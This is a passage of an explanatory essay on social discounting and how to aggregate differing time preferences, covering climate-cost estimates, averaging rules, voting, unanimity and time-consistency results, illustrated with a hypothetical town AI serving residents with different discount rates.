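The new model's discounting parameters look surprisingly like Stern's. With a δ of 0.1%, an η of 0.95 and growth of about 2%, the rate for investments without risk is 2%. Nordhaus still chose his numbers to fit the returns that people earn, rather than adopting Stern's ethics. But returns on safe investments had fallen since 2007, so fitting them no longer required much pure time preference. Barrage and Nordhaus then add 2.5 percentage points for risk, which brings the rate on climate policy to about 4.5% in the near term.

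Other recent estimates are higher. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimated $185 with a discount rate of 2% and $80 with a rate of 3%. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190 in 2023, also at 2%. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many earlier studies with a survey of experts and got an average of $283, with a range from $32 to $874. Bilal and Känzig (2024) put the cost above $1,000, mainly because they found that global heatwaves and storms do much more economic damage than earlier studies had assumed. Economists now disagree about the damage as much as they do about discounting.

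Discounting explains most of the gap between Nordhaus's estimate and the Environmental Protection Agency's. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran their model at a flat 2%, their estimate rose from $50 to about $176. Nordhaus's discount rate is higher than the agency's largely because it includes 2.5 points for risk, and whether it should include them depends on the futures in which cutting emissions pays off most. If climate damage grows with the economy, the benefits will be largest in futures where people are rich, so spending on emissions cuts should earn a risk premium, as shares do. If the worst damage comes in futures that climate change has made poor, cutting emissions works as insurance and the rate should be lower than 2%.

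## Averaging discount rates and other rules for a common rate

A government could compromise between Stern's 1.4% discount rate and Nordhaus's 5.5% by using their midpoint, about 3.5%. But there is more than one way to average two discount rates, and over a century the results can differ almost fourfold.

### Two ways to average

Suppose the town's AI serves two residents and gives their views equal weight. One discounts at 1% a year and the other at 5%. The AI could average the rates and use 3%. It could also average their discount functions, the weights each resident gives to every future date.

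| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Yearly rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 8.2% | 34.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 18.7% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 5.0% | 0.00003% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The two methods agree over one year. After a century, discounting at a steady 3% gives a weight of 5%, while averaging the two residents' weights gives nearly 19%. A £1,000 benefit to the town in a hundred years is therefore worth £50 today by the first method and £187 by the second. The patient resident would value it at £368 and the impatient one at £7.

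The implied rate falls because the impatient resident soon has almost no weight. By year 100 she accounts for less than 2% of the total, so the average is roughly half of the patient resident's weight. Over 300 years, that one-time halving adds only 0.2 percentage points to his 1% rate. According to *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013), the long-run rate for any finite number of people with constant rates is likewise the lowest rate among them.

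*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) describes this as favouring people with a stake in the distant future over those who are indifferent to it. That description leaves out the cost to the impatient resident. She may not mind what happens in a hundred years, but she minds what the town spends today, and she would have to help pay up to £187 for something she values at £7.

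Averaging discount functions also rewards exaggeration, but mainly by the patient. If the patient resident claimed a rate of 0%, the AI would pay up to £503 for the benefit, which is more than he thinks it is worth. If the impatient resident claimed 10%, the figure would only fall from £187 to £184. Averaging the rates rewards exaggeration by either resident, and her claim of 10% would cut the figure under that rule from £50 to £4.

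*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) makes a formal case for averaging the rates. It proves that taking a geometric mean of discount factors, which amounts to averaging the rates, is the only method that meets three conditions. The group's plans must be time-consistent, its ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and it must prefer one dated reward to another whenever every member does.

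The last condition covers only single rewards at single dates, but most projects have costs and benefits at several dates. Suppose a company offers the town £1 million now for the right to dig a gravel pit. Making the pit safe will cost £12 million in 50 years, and in 100 years it will become a second reservoir worth £20 million. The plan is worth £1.08 million today at 1% and £0.15 million at 5%, so both residents want it. At the average rate of 3%, it is worth minus £0.68 million, so an AI using that rate would turn it down.

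Averaging the discount functions can't produce this result, because the average of two positive values is positive. But the town's discount rate then depends on how far off an outcome is, which can lead the town to reverse its own plans.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows how to avoid the conflict when choosing between rewards that arrive at uncertain dates. Suppose a reward will come either today or in 100 years, with equal probability. Using expected discounted value, the patient resident considers this gamble as good as a certain reward in 38 years, and the impatient resident considers it as good as one in 14 years. The group can average those dates and treat the gamble as a certain reward in 26 years. This respects unanimous preferences and keeps stationarity without making either resident a dictator. However, the group can then no longer value gambles by their expected discounted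 value, even though each resident does.

### Gamma discounting and official schedules

The best-known use of averaged discount functions is Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He asked economists by email what real interest rate governments should use for projects to limit climate change, and 2,160 of them answered. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. He also surveyed 50 leading figures in the field separately to see whether they agreed more closely, but their answers varied just as much.

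The answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. If discount rates follow this curve, the average weight on a benefit t years away is (b/(b + t))<sup>a</sup>, where a and b describe the curve's shape. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) estimates a at 2.54 and b at 63.08 from Weitzman's positive answers. These values imply a discount rate of 4.0% over one year, 3.3% over 30 years, 2.4% over 100 and 1.3% over 400. A benefit of £1,000 in a century is then worth £90 today, compared with £18 at a constant 4%.

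Leaving out the negative answers matters a great deal. At a discount rate of −3%, outcomes count for more the later they happen. If Weitzman had averaged every reply directly, one economist who answered −3% would have made a pound of damage in 400 years worth at least £75 today, whatever the other 2,159 said. A method this sensitive to its most extreme respondent needs a rule about whose answers to include, and that rule can affect the result more than the averaging does.

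Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise with ordinary people. They converted the answers that 79,273 respondents to the Global Preference Survey gave about patience and risk into values of δ and η, then calculated the social cost of carbon implied by each person's values. The individual results averaged $30.50 per tonne of carbon (equivalent to 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide). The result for a single person with average preferences was $5.40, so averaging the results rather than the preferences made the figure 5.6 times as high. Under other assumptions, this ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195.

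The $30.50 is higher than the figure for 77% of the respondents, and the median was $7. The $30.50 also depends on how the researchers converted survey scores into discount rates. They stretched the scores to match the range of answers in Drupp and colleagues' survey of economists, and set any negative value to zero. Dong and colleagues show that the result depends partly on the share of people with a value of zero. The survey's patience questions were about benefits to the respondents themselves, so the answers are weak evidence that anyone has a δ of exactly zero for climate damage in 2200.

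By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments all recommended discount rates that decline with the length of a project. Britain's 2003 schedule starts at 3.5% and falls in steps to 1% for outcomes more than 300 years away. Officials have used it to assess a high-speed railway and the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations. Freeman, Groom and Pizer present the theory behind these schedules as a response to uncertainty about the right rate. Such uncertainty is a different problem from disagreement about values, though the arithmetic can look the same.

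### Forecasts or values

Weitzman's question was ambiguous. An economist who answered 4% might have been predicting what safe investments will earn over the coming centuries or saying how much people today ought to care about later generations. The question's mention of an interest rate suggests the first reading, and its mention of climate change may have suggested the second. Weitzman also invited "gut feeling" answers, so some respondents may have had neither clearly in mind.

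Freeman and Groom show that the right way to average economists' answers depends on whether the answers express values or forecast one true number. If they express values, surveying another thousand economists will measure the disagreement more accurately but won't reduce it. Averaging the discount functions is then defensible, though not the only option. If the answers are forecasts, their errors tend to cancel, so adding more forecasts brings the average closer to the truth. The relevant uncertainty is then the uncertainty about the average forecast, which is much smaller than the spread of individual answers.

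With n independent and equally reliable forecasts, the right rate for an outcome t years away is approximately

average forecast − σ<sup>2</sup>t/(2n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasters' errors. With Weitzman's 2,160 answers, this lowers the rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point even after 400 years. Economists read the same textbooks, of course, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also tried assuming that the 2,160 answers contained no more information than 12 independent ones. The 400-year rate was still 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting.

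Treating the answers as values, rather than as forecasts with the information of 12 independent experts, triples the social cost of carbon and raises the value of the railway's benefits by more than half. So an AI that asks residents for a discount rate also has to ask whether it expresses their values or a forecast. Many will mean both, since the Ramsey rule combines a value judgement with a growth forecast.

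### Groups that share what they consume

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, derive a declining discount rate without averaging anyone's opinions. They imagine a group that has a cake to divide at every moment. An efficient plan, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, gives impatient members larger slices early on and patient members larger slices later. They then work out what discount rate the group should use for a project that would shrink today's cake and enlarge a later one.

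The group's rate is a weighted average of the members' rates. People who tolerate large swings in their consumption count for more because they will absorb most of any change. People usually become more tolerant of such swings as they consume more, so patient members count for more over time and the group's rate falls.

In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, one member discounts at 5% and another at 20%, and neither much minds consumption that varies over time. The group's rate stays near 20% for about nine years and then drops sharply towards 5%. Until the drop, the impatient member does nearly all the consuming, so any extra consumption goes to him and the group discounts at his rate. Afterwards the patient member does most of the consuming.

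This answers the complaint about the burden of providing for the far future, because impatient members accept a low long-run rate in return for larger shares early on. But the group needs something it can divide, and members must keep to the plan when the patient ones start to receive their larger shares. The town's common fund might meet these conditions, but the reservoir's water level doesn't because it can't be divided among members.

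Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, use the same method to combine moral views. They compare disagreement about δ to disagreement about abortion or the death penalty, and argue that economists should represent the range of views rather than impose their own. Their formula for the group's discount factor, when two people have equal weight and the same η, is

((e<sup>−δ₁t/η</sup> + e<sup>−δ₂t/η</sup>)/2)<sup>η</sup>.

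With η = 1 this is the average of the two discount functions, and the town's £1,000 is worth £187. With η = 2 it is worth £119. As η rises further, people become so averse to uneven consumption that they hardly trade across time, and the value falls towards the £50 given by averaging the rates. The town's value therefore lies between the results of the two kinds of average, and the more its residents dislike uneven consumption, the closer it is to £50.

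Heal and Millner applied the formula to Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%, with equal weights. For every η between 1 and 3, its social cost of carbon fell between the two economists' figures. With η = 2, wellbeing in a century has about half the weight of wellbeing today, compared with 90% at Stern's rate and 22% at Nordhaus's.

This may not be a compromise between moral views. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's model, patient people get what they want by consuming more later. Someone who thinks that people in 2150 matter as much as people today wants those people to be safe, rather than to consume more herself in 2150, and all of them will share the same climate.

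Even "equal weight" can mean different things. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Jouini and co-authors in which people with different discount rates trade in a market and η = 1. The model gives the simple average of their discount functions only if wealth multiplied by the discount rate, δ, is the same for everyone. Each person spends a share of her wealth every year equal to her own δ, so the patient resident must start out five times as rich as the impatient one for the two to spend equally today. If they start with equal wealth instead, the £187 falls to £67.

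### Votes and unanimity

The town could also let residents vote on the rate. If each resident prefers rates closer to their own, the median rate beats any other in a majority vote. A resident who wants a rate above the median can't raise the median by claiming to want an even higher rate, which is an advantage over both averages.

The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. Suppose 51 residents have a rate of 5% and 49 have a rate of 1%. The median is 5%, and the benefit in a century is worth £7. If two of the 51 switch to 1%, the median falls to 1% and the benefit is worth £368. Under the average of the discount functions, the same switch would raise the benefit's value only from £184 to £191.

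Another approach is to act only when everybody agrees. In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique (2018) asked what rules follow from different principles for handling several discount rates. Their working version sets out a unanimity rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher discounted value at every rate in some range.

Some options are at least as good as others at every possible discount rate. One unit of wellbeing now and another in two years is at least as good as two units next year, because the difference in value is 1 − 2β + β<sup>2</sup> = (1 − β)<sup>2</sup>, where β is the discount factor, and a square is never negative. Chambers and Echenique (2020), in *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters*, work out all the comparisons on which a range of discount factors agrees. An AI could use such a test to discard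 plans that are worse for everyone before people debate the rest.

Unanimity doesn't settle the choices that people argue about. The two residents both approve of the benefit in a century if it costs less than £7 and both reject it if it costs more than £368. At any price in between, the AI would have to leave things as they are, which favours whoever likes the status quo. The result also depends on which range of rates must agree. Both residents want the gravel pit, but there is no unanimity across all rates from 1% to 5%, because someone at 3% would object.

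### Cautious rules

Chambers and Echenique's worst-case rule always gives an answer. The planner first scales the values so that a perfectly level future gets the same score at every rate. For each option, she then calculates the discounted value at every rate in the range and keeps the lowest. The rule favors smoother futures, which Chambers and Echenique regard as a form of fairness between generations.

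This rule sides with the impatient resident on gains, but not always on losses. If the town expects a level future and considers paying for an improvement worth £1,000 in a century, it will pay at most £7, since a higher price would leave the impatient resident worse off. But suppose the future will be level except for a flood in a century that does £1,000 of damage. At 1%, that flood is as bad as losing about £3.66 every year forever. At 5%, paying £75 today is as bad as that same yearly loss. The town would therefore spend up to £75 to prevent the flood, because the patient resident's valuation of the flood is the worst case.

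A milder approach gives extra weight to low valuations without ignoring the others. The planner applies a function that flattens as values rise, averages the results and converts the average back. With a square root, the residents' £368 and £7 become 19.2 and 2.6, which average 10.9, and squaring that gives £119. A logarithm flattens faster and gives £50, the same as averaging the rates. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, by analogy with people who dislike not knowing the odds of a bet.

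Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, apply the idea to deciding when to stop, such as when to sell an asset. They show that as the planner's aversion becomes extreme, she ends up following the highest discount rate in the group.

Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, study a company whose shareholders disagree about how long to wait for their money. The company pays dividends only when its cash reserve exceeds a certain level. In their simulations, that level rises with the share of patient shareholders, so disagreement makes the company more patient, but the level falls as the planner becomes more averse to ambiguity. For some functions, including logarithms, no such threshold rule is stable, because paying a dividend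 changes how much weight the planner gives to each shareholder's rate.

So a planner who is "cautious" in this sense runs the company with a smaller reserve, which most people would call reckless. Here "cautious" means being careful about whose discount rate to trust, and when all the outcomes are gains, the most impatient person always gives the lowest valuation.

Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, propose a version of the worst-case rule that accounts for how much the planner trusts each discount rate. She adds a penalty to the value calculated at each rate, with larger penalties for rates she trusts less. A rate she has no confidence in gets an infinite penalty, so it can never be the worst case. This prevents one eccentric answer from deciding the outcome, but somebody has to set the penalties.

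### Later generations and changes of mind

Earlier work had shown that a planner who uses one constant discount rate and accepts every plan that all living people prefer has to copy one person's rate. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, avoid this by also counting the preferences of future generations. Their planner doesn't have to accept a plan unless every person in every generation prefers it.

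The gravel pit plan would no longer have unanimous support, because in 50 years the impatient resident's successor would face a bill of £12 million for a reservoir that she would value at £1.6 million. An AI with a constant discount rate of 3% could therefore reject the plan without overruling a unanimous vote.

Feng and Ke then ask which constant rates are possible if the planner ignores nobody. Each new generation's concern for its own time adds to the concern earlier generations had for that time, so the weight on a family's interests can't fall faster than that family's own discount rate. If both families want the same things from the reservoir, only their combined weight matters, and any constant rate below 5% is possible. If one family wants irrigation and the other wants fishing, the weights on both uses have to fall together at the planner's single rate. If the plan runs long enough,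 that rate must be below 1%, the lower of the two families' rates.

Since people's tastes nearly always differ, Feng and Ke take this as support for a social discount rate close to zero. But the rule sets only an upper limit on the rate, and it allows the AI to overrule everyone alive. At 0.5%, the AI would pay up to £607 for the benefit in a century, though even the patient resident would pay no more than £368. Economists have long disagreed about whether governments should consider future people's preferences or only those of people alive now.

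In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) models planners who each keep their own theory of how to weigh the future but admit that they might change their minds, rather than combining different people's views. Jaakkola and Millner (2022) explain in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* that such a planner values a plan by adding today's wellbeing to the discounted value of the rest of the plan, as judged by whichever view she may hold next year.

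Suppose each resident sees a 2.5% chance every year of switching to the other's view, or one switch every 40 years on average. The patient resident would then pay about £120 for the benefit in a century, and the impatient one about £58. When neither allowed for switching, their figures differed by a factor of 55. Over very long periods they would both discount at 2.3% a year, in line with Millner's general result that all such planners agree on the long-run rate.

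Jaakkola and Millner found a similar effect in a full climate model. When planners with a wide range of views expected to change their minds once every 40 years, the range of carbon prices they recommended shrank by almost a factor of five. Their plans also stay time-consistent. But the range doesn't always shrink, because two planners who recommend the same price for different reasons may start to disagree once they admit doubt.

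The agreed rate depends heavily on how much doubt people have. If the yearly chance of switching were 0.1% instead of 2.5%, the two residents' long-run rate would be 1.1%. People who expect to change their minds also do not always have a reason to defer to their later views. For example, a man who fears that old age will make him selfish has little reason to give that future self a say now.

### The rules applied to the two residents

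The table shows the most an AI would pay today for a benefit worth £1,000 in a hundred years, if it served two residents with discount rates of 1% and 5%.

| Rule | Most it would pay | Yearly rate implied | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the rates | £50 | 3.0% | Can reject a plan that both residents want |
| Average the discount functions | £187 | 1.7% | The patient resident decides the far future |
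| Share consumption efficiently (η = 2) | £119 | 2.1% | Needs something the residents can divide |
| Median or majority vote | £7 to £368 | 1% to 5% | Two people can't break a tie |
| Unanimity | £7, with no answer from there to £368 | None | Favours the status quo |
| Worst case | £7 (£75 to avoid a loss of the same size) | 5% for a gain | Depends on what counts as a loss |
| Mild aversion to ambiguity (square root) | £119 | 2.1% | Someone has to choose the function |
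| Unanimity across generations, same tastes | More than £7 | Below 5% | Gives a limit rather than a rate |
| Unanimity across generations, different tastes | More than £368 | Below 1% | Can overrule everyone alive |
| Planners who may change their minds (2.5% a year) | £120 and £58 | 2.1% and 2.8% | Leaves two answers |

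## Why a fixed compromise reverses its own plans

An AI that averages people's discount functions will sometimes make a plan and then drop it when the time comes, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose it chooses for two people, who will share the result, and weights them equally. One has a discount factor of 0.5 per period and the other 0.9. This gap is wider than in most real groups, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

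The AI can provide 100 units of benefit now or 130 one period later. The 130 is worth 65 to the impatient person and 117 to the patient one, an average of 91, so the AI takes the 100. If both options are five periods further off, the 100 is worth 31.1 on average and the 130 is worth 35.6, so the AI plans to wait. Five periods later, it faces the original choice and takes the 100.

The impatient person wanted the 100 throughout and the patient person wanted the 130, but how much each had at stake changed. From five periods away, the impatient person loses only 1.1 units by waiting, and the patient person gains 10. Once the 100 is available immediately, the impatient person loses 35 by waiting, and the patient person gains 17.

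Reversals like this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the two people start with a contract for the 100, and a supplier charges a small fee to swap it for a contract for the 130, or to swap it back. The AI pays the fee five periods ahead, because it plans to wait, and pays it again when it reverses that plan. The two people end up with the 100 they started with, minus two fees. A town that half builds a second reservoir and then abandons it suffers the same kind of loss.

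### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Calling the AI's behaviour inconsistent can mean that it fails any of several requirements. Millner and Heal (2016) separate three of them in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*. In the table, V<sub>h</sub>(c) is the value a decision-maker gives to a future c after a history h, and (a, c) means one period of a followed by c. Each condition must hold for every a, c, c′ and h.

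| Property | In words | Exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | At a given date, delaying two options by the same amount does not change which is preferred | V<sub>h</sub>(a, c) ≥ V<sub>h</sub>(a, c′) exactly when V<sub>h</sub>(c) ≥ V<sub>h</sub>(c′) |
| Time consistency | A plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive | V<sub>h</sub>(a, c) ≥ V<sub>h</sub>(a, c′) exactly when V<sub>h,a</sub>(c) ≥ V<sub>h,a</sub>(c′) |
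| Time invariance | The ranking of future prospects is the same at every date, whatever has happened before | V<sub>h</sub>(c) ≥ V<sub>h</sub>(c′) exactly when V<sub>h,a</sub>(c) ≥ V<sub>h,a</sub>(c′) |

Any two of these properties imply the third. The conditions involve only three comparisons between c and c′: one made today with both starting today, one made today with both starting next period, and one made next period with both starting then. Each property requires a different pair of these comparisons to have the same result. If two properties hold, all three comparisons have the same result, so the third property holds as well. Millner and Heal credit the economist Yoram Halevy with this observation.

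The AI in the example is time-invariant, since it takes the 100 whenever the choice is between 100 now and 130 a period later. It isn't stationary, because it prefers to wait for the 130 when both options are delayed by five periods, and it isn't time-consistent, because it later abandons that plan. The same is true of someone with ordinary present bias.

A person can also be time-consistent without the other two properties. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2013) gives the example of someone who would rather have one apple on his 21st birthday than two the day after, but on any other date would wait a day for the second apple. He can know this years ahead and never change his mind, so his plans hold even though he treats one date differently from all the others.

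A person who discounts exponentially has all three properties, so economists who study individuals seldom need to distinguish them. The differences matter when two such people with different discount factors decide together.

### Why other fixed rules don't help

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. They consider a group whose members all experience the same stream of outcomes and each discount it exponentially. If the members' discount factors differ at all, no rule for valuing these streams can meet three conditions at once: it prefers one stream to another whenever every member does (the Pareto principle), it is time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense, and it does not simply copy one member's preferences (non-dictatorship).

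The proof starts from a result by Tjalling Koopmans. If a ranking is stationary and does not depend on periods in which the two streams are identical, it must be a discounted sum with a single constant discount factor. So the group needs one factor, but this result does not determine which.

Suppose it picks a factor δ that belongs to none of its members. There is then always a project that every member wants and the group rejects. Let the project add δ<sup>2</sup> − k units of wellbeing now, take away 2δ next period and add 1 the period after, where k is a small positive number. A member with discount factor β values it at

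δ<sup>2</sup> − k − 2δβ + β<sup>2</sup> = (β − δ)<sup>2</sup> − k.

This is positive for every member if k is small enough, because no member's β equals δ. But the group uses δ, so the squared term is zero and the group values the project at −k.

The two people with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would each place a value of 3 on a project that adds 48 units now, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after. A group using a factor of 0.7 would value the same project at −1 and reject it. The gravel pit, which both residents wanted but which was rejected at the average rate, has the same pattern of gain, loss and gain.

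The group therefore has to use some member's own discount factor. By a similar argument, it must also adopt that member's view of how good each outcome is, unless several members share the factor, in which case it can combine their views. The theorem requires outcomes in at least three periods, because with only two, averaging the discount factors never overrules a unanimous group.

Economists had already found parts of this result. Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein pointed out in the 1960s that a society whose members have different discount rates does not have one constant rate, and Stéphane Zuber proved a related theorem for people who each consume separately. Pitis later derived a counterpart for artificial agents.

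A group could give up the single constant discount factor and use a different weight for each date, as the averaging AI does. Jackson and Yariv show that if the members agree on how good each outcome is and differ only in patience, the Pareto principle then requires the group to use a weighted sum of its members' valuations. If more than one discount factor has a positive weight in that sum, the group is present-biased.

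In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on an outcome t periods away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe impulsive people. A researcher who saw only the group's decisions could conclude that its members can't stick to their plans, even though all of them can.

### Voting on plans

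Since no valuation rule works, a town might let its residents vote instead. A vote on the discount rate can settle on the median rate, but voting on plans is less reliable. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, three people have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The first cares only about the first year, the second gives each year half the weight of the year before, and the third counts all years equally. They must choose among three plans, shown here with numbers chosen for simplicity.

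| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Late beats Steady by two votes to one, because the most impatient person and the most patient person both prefer Late. Early beats Late, and Steady beats Early, by the same margin. The majority's preferences are therefore intransitive (they form a cycle), and no plan beats both of the others.

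Choosing the median voter's favorite plan doesn't resolve the disagreement, because her favorite, Steady, loses to Late. If an AI had the residents vote on two plans and then on the winner against the third, it could make any plan win by choosing the order. For example, starting with Steady against Late makes Early the final winner, and starting with Late against Early makes Steady the final winner.

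Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting must produce such circles somewhere if no majority shares a discount factor and people can propose any plan. The circles disappear if the only difference between any two plans is that one moves benefits earlier or later. A vote between a small release of water now and a larger one next summer is therefore safe. Circles arise with plans like Late, which is better than Steady at the beginning and end but worse in the middle, so the most and least patient people prefer it while the person between them prefers Steady.

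This happens with real voters too. In slides also titled *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) described a laboratory test in which groups of three people voted on pairs of plans. Circles appeared 80% to 100% as often as they would have if everyone had voted selfishly.

Voting avoids the reversal that opened this discussion. No voter's ranking of two plans changes as the date approaches, so the majority's choice between them doesn't change either. But under voting, the town's decision depends on who sets the agenda.

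### Weights that change over time

Millner and Heal accept Jackson and Yariv's mathematics but dispute what it means. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean stationarity, and they assume without saying so that the group is time-invariant. Their theorem therefore shows that a group can't be stationary. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, so a group that isn't stationary has to give up at least one of the two. It can choose which, and it can keep its plans if it stops using the same weights at every date.

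Jackson and Yariv partly anticipate this. They mention in a footnote that other economists call a plan "consistent" if nobody later overturns it, and that this meaning is similar to their own when people evaluate streams the same way in every period. Millner and Heal argue that a group need not evaluate them that way.

A short calculation gives the right weights. Suppose the group gives person i a welfare weight of w<sub>i</sub>(τ) at date τ, and i has a discount factor of β<sub>i</sub>. Let S<sub>i</sub> be the value i will put, when the next period arrives, on everything from then on.

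1. At date τ, the group values that part of the plan at the sum of w<sub>i</sub>(τ)β<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub> over all its members, because each member discounts it by one period.
2. At date τ + 1, the group values the same part at the sum of w<sub>i</sub>(τ + 1)S<sub>i</sub>.
3. The two sums rank all plans in the same way if w<sub>i</sub>(τ + 1) is proportional to w<sub>i</sub>(τ)β<sub>i</sub>. So each person's weight has to shrink every period by that person's own discount factor.
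4. Repeating this from date 0, and dividing by the total so that the weights add up to 1, gives

w<sub>i</sub>(τ) = w<sub>i</sub>(0)β<sub>i</sub><sup>τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>(0)β<sub>j</sub><sup>τ</sup>.

In the opening example, the impatient person's weight falls from 50% to 5% after five periods, and the patient person's rises to 95%. When the choice arrives, 130 a period later is worth 114 under these weights, so the AI waits as planned.

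The group would behave exactly the same way if it chose a complete plan at date 0, with fixed weights, and never revised it. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's total wellbeing since date 0. A binding contract would have the same effect if nobody could renegotiate it.

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same weights by looking for efficient plans among people with different discount factors who divide what they consume. Gollier and Zeckhauser do this too, but Alcalá's group also pools its savings. In an efficient plan, each person's weight changes from one period to the next in proportion to that person's discount factor. The group's discount factor at any date is the average of its members' factors, weighted by their current weights.

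The drawback of keeping plans is that more patient people gain influence over time. With yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 and equal starting weights, their influence grows as follows.

| Years since the start | Patient person's weight | Impatient person's weight | Group's yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 74% | 26% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 89% | 11% | 1.5% |
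| 100 | 98% | 2% | 1.1% |

Giving the impatient person a larger starting weight delays this but can't prevent it. If she starts with 90%, the patient person overtakes her after about 53 years and has 87% of the weight after a century.

The drift also puts the arrangement at risk, because the formula keeps the group's plans consistent only while the members continue to accept it. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) describe how an impatient spouse can have a growing reason to demand new terms or threaten to leave as his share of the couple's spending falls over the years. A resident who had an equal say when the town installed its AI, but has 11% fifty years later, might likewise campaign to replace it.

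### The twins' inheritance

Someone who discounts exponentially makes the same choices whether she cares only about her future or about her whole life since some starting date, because nothing she does can change the past. So we can't tell from her behaviour whether a group that includes her should stick to its plans or keep giving its members the same weights. Millner and Heal treat this as an ethical question and test it on two cases.

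In one example, the twins Ada and Bertha are single, childless and equally rich. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. On their 60th birthday, they learn that they will inherit the fortune of a distant cousin they never met, who died without a will. A time-consistent planner who thinks they deserve equal shares gives each of them half, lets them spend it as they please and never needs to intervene again.

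A time-invariant planner also starts by giving each twin half. Ten years later, someone asks her to check on them, and Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has of hers. The planner reasons that the past is over and that the twins are in the same situation as before, only older. So she takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada, who spends them on "fast cars and fancy footwear".

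Suppose the twins each receive £500,000 and earn no interest. Each year Ada spends 5% of what she has left, and Bertha spends 1%. After ten years Ada has about £299,000 and Bertha about £452,000, so the planner takes £76,000 from Bertha. If Bertha had expected this, she would have had much less reason to save.

Most people would side with Bertha, as Millner and Heal expect. The case also makes the drift of weight look less strange. After ten years Bertha owns 60% of the remaining money. The formula gives the same weight, after ten years, to a person with a discount factor of 0.99 when the other person's is 0.95. Bertha has more say over what is left because Ada has spent more of her own share.

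However, this defence depends on the twins being able to divide the money. The reservoir has one water level for everyone. Unlike Ada, who got a larger share of the money in the early years, an impatient resident whose weight has fallen to 11% never got a larger share of the water. She has lived with the same compromise as her patient neighbour, and for most of that time it has been moving away from what she prefers. The town could make up for this by paying her something early on, or by giving her a larger say at the start. Without some compensation, the twins' example is a good argument for keeping promises about divisible things, but a weaker one for letting patient people take over shared decisions.

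### The nation's oil

In Millner and Heal's other case, a nation discovers an oil deposit large enough to provide income for many generations. It invests the income in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Every generation includes "Avaricious" citizens, who favour a high discount rate between generations, and "Benevolent" citizens, who favour a low one. In every period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much oil to extract.

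Millner and Heal's ideal solution is to add up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, using moral weights that don't depend on anyone's opinion. This would be time-consistent, but it would require today's citizens to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter, and Millner and Heal doubt they would.

They think it more likely that each generation will strike its own bargain between its Avaricious and Benevolent members. If the mix of opinions stays the same, so will the bargain. The nation's decisions will then be time-invariant, and it will keep reversing its plans. If each period in the opening example is a generation, with half the citizens at 0.5 and half at 0.9, every generation takes the 100 for itself and hopes that the generation five periods later will leave the oil in the ground for a return of 130. But that generation makes the same calculation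 and takes the 100 too.

Millner and Heal offer this as a prediction of how nations behave, without endorsing it. But the weight formula is also hard to defend here. After five generations, it would leave Avaricious citizens with 5% of the influence even if they made up half the population. Ada had a smaller share after ten years because of her own spending, but an Avaricious citizen born five generations after the discovery has spent nothing. She would have less say only because earlier people who shared her opinion were impatient.

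The twins are present from beginning to end, so what happened earlier is part of what each of them has received, whereas the nation's citizens are replaced over time. A town is between the two. Most of its residents will still be there in five years, but hardly any in a hundred, so a formula that counts from the date the town installs its AI becomes less and less fair to the people it governs. Restarting the count for newcomers would be fairer to them, but it would bring back the reversals.

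### Planners in the laboratory

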